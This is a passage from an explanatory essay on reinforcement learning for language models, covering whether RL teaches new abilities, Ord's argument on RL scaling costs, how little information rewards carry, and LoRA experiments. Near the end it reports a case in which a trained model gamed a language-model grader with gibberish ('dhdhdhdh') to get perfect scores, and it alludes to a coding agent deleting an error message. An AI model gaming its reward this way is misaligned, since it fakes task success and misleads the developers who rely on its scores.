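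*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same view for easy problems. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL and right after it when always picking the most likely token. When tokens were sampled randomly instead, the model before RL solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Short RL mostly changed how the model formatted its answers, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. But we would least expect RL to teach a model new abilities on problems this easy.

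### Problems that no attempt solved

The strongest evidence that RL teaches new abilities comes from tasks on which the base model fails. Liu and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged RL widened coverage on such tasks, including puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues object that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell how a model found a new method or whether it had seen something similar before.

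Sun and colleagues therefore built tasks that no model could have seen. They took Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for its solutions. A program in this language can only remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and choose where to send the robot based on what it finds. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every robot whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

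The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, because every attempt scored 0. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

Using the two rewards in turn worked. The researchers warmed the model up with partial credit, then switched to pass or fail. For about 450 updates, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model could solve the whole family. The researchers call this grokking, which is when a model suddenly generalises after a long period without visible progress.

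Practice on a related set of puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if those puzzles involved a similar idea. The model was prepared for this family by practice at matching more complicated patterns, but not by equally hard practice at treating the colours as binary numbers.

Failing 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles doesn't prove that a solution was impossible. If the puzzles were equally hard, 12,800 failures would still be compatible with a success rate of about one in 4,000. But going from at most one in 4,000 to succeeding nearly every time is a very large change, and ordinary RL had failed to produce it.

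On a harder family of problems, the method raised partial credit slightly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a correct program.

Sun and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out how far newly learned skills carry. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with 1,000 problems for each of six skills, such as handling a moving container or gravity. Then they tested it on harder problems and on new situations:

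| Test problems | Fully correct after RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| Two skills combined for the first time | 60–70% |
| A different kind of motion | Near 0% |

Before training, the model had almost never solved the combined problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL combines skills from pre-training into new ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are unusually easy to combine, because the code for gravity and the code for a moving container can go into the same program. In an earlier study of mathematics, they had seen much weaker results. The last row of the table includes problems in which balls start in a special position and then repeat the same path forever. Solving these requires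 noticing something about the motion that the training problems never called for.

### What happens to a single move

Chess allows a closer look because each position has a limited number of legal moves, so a researcher can calculate the probability the model gives each one before and after RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* first tests the simplest version of the idea that RL only brings out existing abilities, which is that RL just makes the model more confident. In that case, RL would raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With a power of 2, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. The order would never change, so if the most likely move was wrong before RL, it would still be the most likely move afterward.

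RL did more than that. After 750 updates of a 50-million-parameter model, the best-fitting power closed only 17% of the gap between the old and new probabilities. The changes depended on the difficulty of the puzzle:

- On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three.
- On harder ones, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three.
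- On those same harder puzzles, it also more often strengthened the wrong move that the model had preferred all along, while the correct one stayed outside the top three.

The last two effects change coverage in opposite directions, which probably explains why pass@16 barely changed. In one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. By the end of RL, the right move had the highest probability, although a different wrong move also kept a substantial share.

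These results don't show that RL found moves the model could never have played. A move with a 4% probability turns up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. The comparison also starts from the model after supervised fine-tuning, and that model had already spread its probability over more moves in the puzzle with the 95% favourite.

In their written reasoning, the models also covered more alternatives and better moves after RL, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

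### Both results in the same model

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues found wider coverage on some tests and narrower coverage on others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on mathematics problems and made 1,024 attempts at every test problem:

| Test | 1 attempt, before and after RL | 1,024 attempts, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
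| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100.0% → 97.5% |

They also trained a Google model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. Across the two models, coverage in mathematics fell in five of six comparisons, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Coverage rose most on BoxNet, a task where models plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. The base models rarely succeed at it.

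Some of these differences mean very little. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall on the 2024 test is from 27 solved problems to 25. The base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. On the 2025 test, RL added two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would get a question right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Full coverage on that test shows that the base model varies its answers, but it is little evidence that the model knows the science.

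Other differences are too large to be chance. One BoxNet problem requires moving a blue box to a neighbouring square before taking it to its target. Gemma failed it 1,024 times before RL and solved it 749 times afterwards. Qwen showed an equally clear loss in programming. The base model solved a problem about sums of differences in 375 of its attempts. After RL on mathematics and code together, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. The base model had sometimes sorted the numbers first, which makes a fast solution possible.

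Cheng and colleagues explain both outcomes with a simplified version of training, in which RL only changes how often the model picks each strategy it already has. A preference learned on one problem spreads to similar ones. Coverage within 1,024 attempts depends mostly on problems with a success rate near one in a thousand. It rises if the right strategy for many of these problems becomes ten times as common, and falls if that strategy becomes ten times as rare. They prove that coverage can rise or fall without any new strategy, so wider coverage alone is not evidence that RL has discovered one.

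They also had another language model group answers to 240 questions by method, with 16 answers per question from the base model and 16 from the RL-trained model. The trained model used fewer methods per question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

Sixteen answers are far too few to treat the 12.7% as the share of new ideas. A method that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of being missing from a batch of 16, and one that it uses in 1% has an 85% chance. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would also contain methods missing from the first, and the 12.7% should be compared with the share of those methods in the second batch.

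In one of the examples, a question about finding patterns in text, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a much faster method. But the base model already knew binary search, since it used it in half of its answers to another question. At most, RL taught it to apply a familiar method to a new problem. That can be valuable, and much of human problem-solving consists of it.

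### Do the gains carry over to other subjects?

A model that had learned to reason better in general should improve outside mathematics as well. Cheng and colleagues tested their two models on 14 benchmarks in other areas. After RL on the same mathematics problems, Qwen improved on eight of them and Gemma on four. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
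|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Performance in planning, science and tool use rose in one model and fell in the other, so transfer from mathematics to these areas depends at least as much on the starting model as on the training. Gemma also gained much less in mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer.

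Some of the losses look superficial. In one ToolUse problem, Qwen wrote the correct call before RL. After RL it wrote the same call, but then wrote a request for the result, made up more of the conversation and repeated the call. The grader marked this response wrong, though Qwen could evidently still call the tool. A developer could probably fix this quickly by including tool use in the RL, and large developers do train on a mixture of tasks.

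Imitation did more damage than RL. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen got worse on ten. But imitation also taught Qwen far more mathematics, raising its AIME 2024 score to 63.0%, almost twice its score after RL. RL preserved more of what the model could already do, but it was a slower way to learn something new than imitating a stronger model, which isn't an option for the strongest model in the world.

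### One success in a billion

More attempts will not settle the argument, because a language model gives every possible token some probability, so any model could produce any correct answer. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even tokens picked at random would produce a valid solution. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem is therefore trivially true unless we specify how many attempts we allow. Failure is also inconclusive, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 0.3%. Pass@k also usually checks only the final answer, and Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2026) showing that the comparison can change when researchers require correct reasoning as well.

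Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in a billion attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, a billion attempts would take 10 trillion tokens, about two thirds as many as DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained on. If RL made the model solve the problem every time, users wouldn't care that the base model could already solve it on rare occasions.

The low rate still matters to the developer, however, because it determines whether RL can find the solution. If DeepSeek had spent all of R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million training attempts on this problem, with a pass-or-fail reward, the chance of even one success would have been about 0.5%.

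The outcome would be different if the solution had three steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand, and the model could earn a reward for each. In a few thousand attempts, the model would complete the first step several times. Once RL had made that step common, the model would complete the second several times in a few thousand more attempts, and then the third in the same way. If each step ended up succeeding 90% of the time, the model would solve the problem 73% of the time. Each update would only strengthen something the model already did occasionally, as Yue and colleagues say RL does, but the model would still gain an ability that the base model lacked in practice.

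Partial credit may have worked in a similar way for Sun and colleagues' model. Partial credit failed on their harder puzzles, where passing a few more tests evidently didn't bring the model closer to a correct program. No one could have predicted either result from the base model's pass@128, which was zero on the puzzles the model later learned to solve.

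## How much of the gain comes from longer thinking at the time of use?

R1-Zero's answers became much longer during RL, and part of its improvement came from this longer reasoning. RL training is a one-time cost for the developer, but a longer chain of thought adds to the cost of every answer. If most of the gain depends on longer answers, before-and-after scores overstate RL's contribution, and further progress will make models more expensive to use.

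Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that most of the gain depends on longer answers and that developers would soon be unable to afford much more RL. Oxford's archive lists the paper as a preprint without peer review.

### Dividing one model's improvement

Ord first looked at Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, which can think for different lengths of time. He plotted its scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. He then measured how far below that line Anthropic's October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5 fell, assuming that Sonnet 3.7 had been built from it. That gap is the gain from RL at the same answer length. The rest of the gain came from answers up to 30 times as long.

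| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers estimated that about half of the gain came from RL training and half from longer thinking. They credited RL with all of Sonnet 3.7's improvement over the older model when its thinking was turned off, although its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's.

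How to divide the gain between RL training and longer thinking is partly an accounting choice, because most of the gain needed both. Without RL, the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord accepts this, and writes that helping models use longer chains of thought may turn out to be RL's most important legacy.

### o1's two charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published one chart of the model's AIME score against RL compute and another against inference compute. Both use logarithmic scales, and Ord reads each as covering about a hundredfold increase:

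| Compute that grows a hundredfold | AIME score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | About 20% → 80% | 30 points |
| RL | About 33% → 66% | 16.5 points |

The RL line is about half as steep as the line for thinking, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. By Ord's rule, 10 times as much RL produces the same gain as about 3 times as much thinking, and 10,000 times as much RL produces the same gain as 100 times as much thinking.

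These are round numbers. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much RL. Ord reads OpenAI's later chart for o3 as showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, the same gain from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times as much.

Ord also compared successive models. o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which fits the rule if o3 had ten times as much RL. On two other tests, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, but this can't confirm the rule, because Ord used the rule to infer that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. Both comparisons also include the effects of anything else OpenAI improved between models, so they don't isolate the effect of RL.

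The charts are weak evidence for a general law. OpenAI left the numbers off o1's compute axes, both RL curves are for the AIME, and no other leading developer had published comparable curves. In support of such a law, Ord argues that rival models performed about as well as OpenAI's, so the rivals' RL probably wasn't much more efficient.

RL's line may be flatter because attempts get longer as training goes on, an explanation Ord and a reader worked out in the discussion of the essay. Ord had first linked the slope to how little information a reward carries, but a constant handicap of that kind would shift the line sideways without changing its slope. If attempts grow longer in proportion to the number of updates so far, as R1-Zero's roughly did, a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many updates. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, that alone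 would halve the slope. The reader added that repeating too few tasks would flatten the line further. Developers can address both causes by controlling the length of attempts and adding tasks, so the slope on o1's chart needn't apply to later models.

### What another tenfold increase costs

Early gains from RL took little extra compute because RL started so small. If pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and RL takes 0.01, multiplying RL by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1. Once RL takes as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5.

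| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 → 10 | 5.5 |
| 10 → 100 | 9.2 |

By Ord's rule, each row adds roughly the same improvement. He took xAI's chart for Grok 4 as a sign that xAI had already reached the third row, and thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected another tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

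But whether RL is cheap depends on what the developer would otherwise spend on longer thinking. Tripling a model's thinking adds twice the current cost of serving it to users, while multiplying its RL by ten adds nine times the current cost of RL. If both bring the same improvement, adding RL is cheaper when the current cost of RL is less than two ninths, or about 22%, of the current cost of serving.

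A popular model may stay below that limit for a long time. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Dwarkesh Patel puts inference at about a quarter of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 and guesses that it is now half or more. If it is half, and final training runs still take about a tenth of the rest, as they did of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, then serving would cost ten times as much as final training. Even if RL made up half of that training, it would cost only 5% as much as serving, and increasing RL tenfold would still cost less than tripling the amount of thinking the model does for every user. This estimate leaves out the extra experiments that larger RL runs need, but it suggests that scaling up RL can still be worthwhile after spending on it matches spending on pre-training.

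### A millionfold increase for one GPT

Ord then asks how much RL it would take to match a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. His calculation has three parts:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before.
2. Estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI suggest that matching 100 times as much training takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference.
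3. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so the three become six, or a millionfold increase.

Ord writes that for Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size.

The second part is the least certain, because the exchange rate between training and inference depends on how a model uses the extra inference. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* compares several techniques but gives no rate for chain of thought, the technique reasoning models use. Some of its other rates apply only over about a tenfold range of training compute, so it isn't safe to extend them to a hundredfold change.

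*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate by comparing published results for many models. The best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases), but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The estimate counts tokens rather than FLOP, and a smaller model uses fewer FLOP for each token.

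Small changes in the exchange rate make an enormous difference to the answer, because they change an exponent:

| Exchange rate from | Tenfold increases in inference that match one in training | RL needed to match 100 times the pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1.5 | 1,000,000 times |
| Epoch AI, tree search | 1.0 | 10,000 times |
| Epoch AI, many attempts with cheap checking | 2.0 | 100,000,000 times |
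| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | 1.16 | About 43,000 times |

The table keeps Ord's assumption that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference. If better methods reduced that to 1.5 times as many, his own figure would fall from a million to about 32,000. In all these cases, RL still seems to need a far larger increase in compute than pre-training for the same gain, but the millionfold figure is little more than a guess.

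### Does the extra cost last?

Ord's essay suggests that longer thinking will permanently add to the cost of using AI. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, this is often more efficient than further training. But it argues that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, that Ord had little data on RL, and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The experiments with fitted curves support the last point, since changes to the training recipe made RL faster and sometimes raised the highest performance it could reach.

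The fall in prices is large but hard to measure. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, and quotes estimates for other tests that range from 9 to 900. If longer thinking made an answer cost 30 times as much, the price would return to its old level in under ten months at a factor of 73 a year, or in about a year and a half at a factor of 9. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that prices for a given score fall very fast, but notes that much of the progress at the top came from using more expensive models. So a user who always wants the best model doesn't get the whole benefit.

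In the discussion of his essay, Ord doubted that consumers would pay for much longer thinking, since people who now pay about a dollar a day for AI would have to pay about $1,000 a day for a thousand times as much. His critics replied that a model that can do longer tasks is worth more. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026) makes the same point more precisely. Spending per task can rise because models take on larger jobs, which would also have cost more to give to a person, or because they use more compute for the same job. Only the second kind of increase makes AI more expensive relative to human labour.

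Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and that this percentage has not risen as models improved. If so, the models' cost on such tasks could grow about thirtyfold before it matched a person's.

For a given generation of models, though, costs do seem to rise faster than the length of the task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the institute found that AI agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute and millions on a task that takes an hour. The longer task takes a person sixty times as long, but an agent uses roughly a thousand times as many tokens on it. Redwood's percentage can stay flat only if newer models use fewer tokens for the same task or each token gets cheaper.

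### What longer thinking can't replace

RL and longer thinking are only partial substitutes, although Ord treats them as interchangeable in his exchange rates. His rule implies that a model with a ten-thousandth of the RL would match the fully trained one if it thought 100 times as long. Several of his critics doubted this because they expected the less trained model to stop improving long before it had used all those tokens.

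Measurements from 2026 mostly support the critics. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every period studied, though newer models could usually use more tokens before this happened. Models with more training compute also scored higher with any number of tokens. The AI Security Institute tested leading models on seven benchmarks with different token limits and found that newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones did. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones, however much was spent.

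None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RL, since newer models also differ in their pre-training. They do show that better training raises the limit on what longer thinking can achieve, so developers can't rely on longer thinking alone.

The benefit of longer thinking also depends on the task. In the AI Security Institute's tests, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased success on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, all the models levelled off within the standard limit. The institute thinks this is because extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Tasks that allow such checks are also the ones where RL has a reliable reward.

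### Thinking for longer than in training

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, November 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a model can benefit from more thinking. Suppose a model's attempts during RL were never longer than 100,000 tokens. It might improve as it thinks for up to 100,000 tokens and then stop improving, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or more, although it never practised at that length. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

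A few unusually long attempts in training shouldn't change the verdict, so Tillman measures from a length N below which 99% of the training compute was used. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers:

- **Ceiling:** how many times N the model can use before it stops improving. If it improves up to 20 times N, the ceiling is 20.
- **Slope:** how the gains beyond N compare with what the earlier trend would predict. If the trend predicts 10 more points at ten times N and the model gains 5, the slope is 0.5.

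Tillman believes that o1 and R1 could hardly extrapolate at all, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some subjects. The evidence for the claim about early models is fairly good. *e3*, a 2025 paper, found that most reasoning models of the time did not improve when they thought for longer than they had in training. R1-Zero's accuracy also jumped after its length limit doubled, which suggests that the old limit was holding it back. *e3* shows that a model can get past this problem if it is trained to string together steps such as proposing an answer, checking it and trying another approach.

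Outsiders have a harder time judging how well the latest models extrapolate, because they don't know how long the attempts in training were. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the newest models' scores on cybersecurity tasks were still rising beyond 100 million tokens. Xiaomi's agents averaged at most 150,000 tokens per attempt in training. If the leading developers train on attempts about that long, their models are extrapolating several hundredfold, but they may well train on much longer ones.

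Ord's case that RL is becoming unaffordable would be weaker if models could extrapolate, meaning think usefully for longer than they did in training. They could then practise on short attempts, and RL compute could grow much more slowly than the useful thinking it makes possible. Otherwise, a hundred times as much useful thinking would require training attempts a hundred times as long. Users would still have to pay for the longer thinking. Tillman expects extrapolation to improve as models get better at managing long contexts and as more agents work together, but more slowly in subjects where partial progress is hard to recognise.

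### Did progress slow in 2026?

Ord said in the discussion that he expected AI progress to slow, although his main claim was that extra compute would contribute less to that progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, similarly forecast that the pace would probably fall in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

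That is evidence against a general slowdown, but it doesn't refute Ord's claim about RL compute. The index measures finished models, usually with plenty of time to think, so RL, pre-training and longer thinking all contribute to the gain. No developer has published figures showing how much each contributed.

METR came closest to seeing such figures when it investigated Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index, including unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. So Ord could be right about compute even if better methods speed up progress. METR also saw internal data on both pre-training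 and RL, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

OpenAI has since published a measurement of pre-training alone in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives its models' loss in predicting the company's own code. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing important mathematical results. With natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 40% to 47%. A chain of thought doesn't lower this loss, however much it improves a model's answers.

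Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150. Since the loss changed little between those two models, most of the gain probably came from post-training and longer thinking. This fits Kourabi and Patel's belief that OpenAI kept using the same base model for 18 months. Pre-training contributed much more in 2026, and RL and longer thinking probably made up a smaller share of OpenAI's gains than before. OpenAI attributes the fall in loss mostly to long-term investment in research and compute.

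Ord suspects the shape of this curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it's possible, because OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the loss per token depends on that division. Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from RL and how much from longer thinking, because neither affects the loss of a base model.

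## Does a reward carry enough information to learn from?

The longer a model thinks during RL, the more tokens it writes before it gets a reward. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took 100 tokens or a million. LeCun called RL the cherry on the cake for much the same reason, and researchers have since quantified the problem for language models.

If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward provides on average

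H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, which is the maximum. At 1% it is only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. At 99% it is also 0.08 bits, so each attempt teaches very little when a developer tries to make a good model almost perfectly reliable.

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares this with prediction, where the model sees the right answer and learns −log₂ p bits from it. For a one-token answer, the two compare as follows:

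| Chance that the model answers correctly | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

Patel assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute. A model that starts at 1 in 100,000 then needs five tenfold rises to reach 100%, and four of them happen below 10%, where a reward provides less than half a bit of information. This is a good argument for pre-training a model before RL and for choosing problems of the right difficulty, and developers already do both.

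### A thousandth to a millionth

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord argues that each reward in RL contains little information for the number of tokens the model generates to get it. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 16 bits, but text is fairly predictable, so he estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from each token for most of pre-training. In RL, an attempt at a hard mathematics problem might take more than 10,000 tokens, so the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent doing work that takes a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses a million tokens, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that RL provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pre-training does.

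R1-Zero's figures fall within that range. Its 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits in 100,000 GPU-hours, or 53 bits per GPU-hour. At 3 bits per token, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 provided about 17 million bits per GPU-hour, more than 300,000 times as many. Yet R1-Zero still improved greatly at competition mathematics, so the number of bits is evidently a poor predictor of how much a model will improve.

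Ord accepts that the argument may matter less than it first seems. It puts an upper limit on how much a model could learn from a reward, but doesn't establish how much the model does learn or needs to learn. Some bits are also more useful than others. Some of the 3 bits in a token of web text only encode which of two synonyms an author chose, or how somebody worded a hasty comment, while whether a program passed its tests is nearly always relevant to writing programs.

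Ord's best guess is that RL teaches models a narrower range of abilities than pre-training because it gives them less information. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so new models used to surprise even their developers with what they could do. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL, which can make a model very good at the tasks it practises without helping much elsewhere. This fits the mixed results that Cheng and colleagues got outside mathematics.

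### Karpathy's straw

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related complaint in an October 2025 interview with Patel. A model may make a hundred attempts at a problem and reach the right answer in three. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including those in any mistaken steps. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would instead review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

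He is right about individual attempts, as the coding agent's deleted error message showed, but such accidents tend to average out. With 100 times as many independent attempts, the total push on a useful habit grows about a hundredfold, while the accidental push on a useless one typically grows only tenfold. Learning this way is wasteful, but it works if the developer can run enough attempts.

Karpathy also said that everything before RL was much worse, and that RL can find solutions a person might never think of. By April 2026 he was describing "dramatic strides" in programming, in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). He attributed them partly to rewards that a program can verify and partly to the work's commercial value, which leads developers to focus on it.

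### How little a model needs to change

A model that absorbs little information during RL should need only a small change to its weights. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + γBA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, γ is a constant, and B and A are much thinner matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row, so LoRA adjusts only 8,192.

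*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In RL on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, its smallest size. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, small LoRAs ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

Schulman had expected this from the form of the policy gradient. Each update is a direction multiplied by an advantage, which is a single number. The direction depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so any information about the task in the update must come from the advantage. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 addition had 3 million parameters. The experiment therefore shows that the addition was big enough, but it doesn't show that the model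 absorbed as little as 320,000 bits.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They fixed nearly everything about the addition in advance, partly at random, and trained only a few numbers that determine how to combine the fixed parts. These are a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Parameters trained with RL | Average score |
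|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), produced about two thirds of the gain from training the whole model. The training run included roughly 200,000 attempts, so the rewards could have provided about a thousand times as much information as those numbers can store.

Supervised fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large as RL did to reach the same performance. With 13 parameters, it brought the model to 83% on the school problems in GSM8K, compared with 91% for RL. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a worked solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its wording, and nothing in it marks the ones that do. A model trained to imitate the solution has to store them all, whereas RL consistently reinforces only what correlates with success.

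School mathematics can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have known how to solve these problems, and the 13 numbers made it use that knowledge more often. The researchers add that Qwen's models may have seen similar problems in pre-training, and Llama models needed more parameters for the same task. This agrees with the evidence that short RL mostly brings out existing abilities. A reward carries plenty of information for that, but too little to teach a model a large body of facts. The 5.3 million bits R1-Zero could have received come to about 660 kilobytes, far less than an encyclopedia.

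### Feedback before the end of an attempt

Developers can also try to get more feedback from each attempt by scoring every step or by using a value model, as PPO does. A value model estimates the coming reward, and if its estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.7 after a step, that step gets a credit of 0.4. Patel points out that such an estimate could also save compute, because training would not have to wait for the end of the attempt.

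Both methods usually add a second model that the policy can learn to exploit. Karpathy described a case in which a language model graded solutions and the model being trained suddenly appeared to solve every math problem. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which was absent from the grader's training data and received a perfect score. Adding such examples to the grader's training data fixes them one at a time, but he expects there will always be others.

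### A teacher that grades every token

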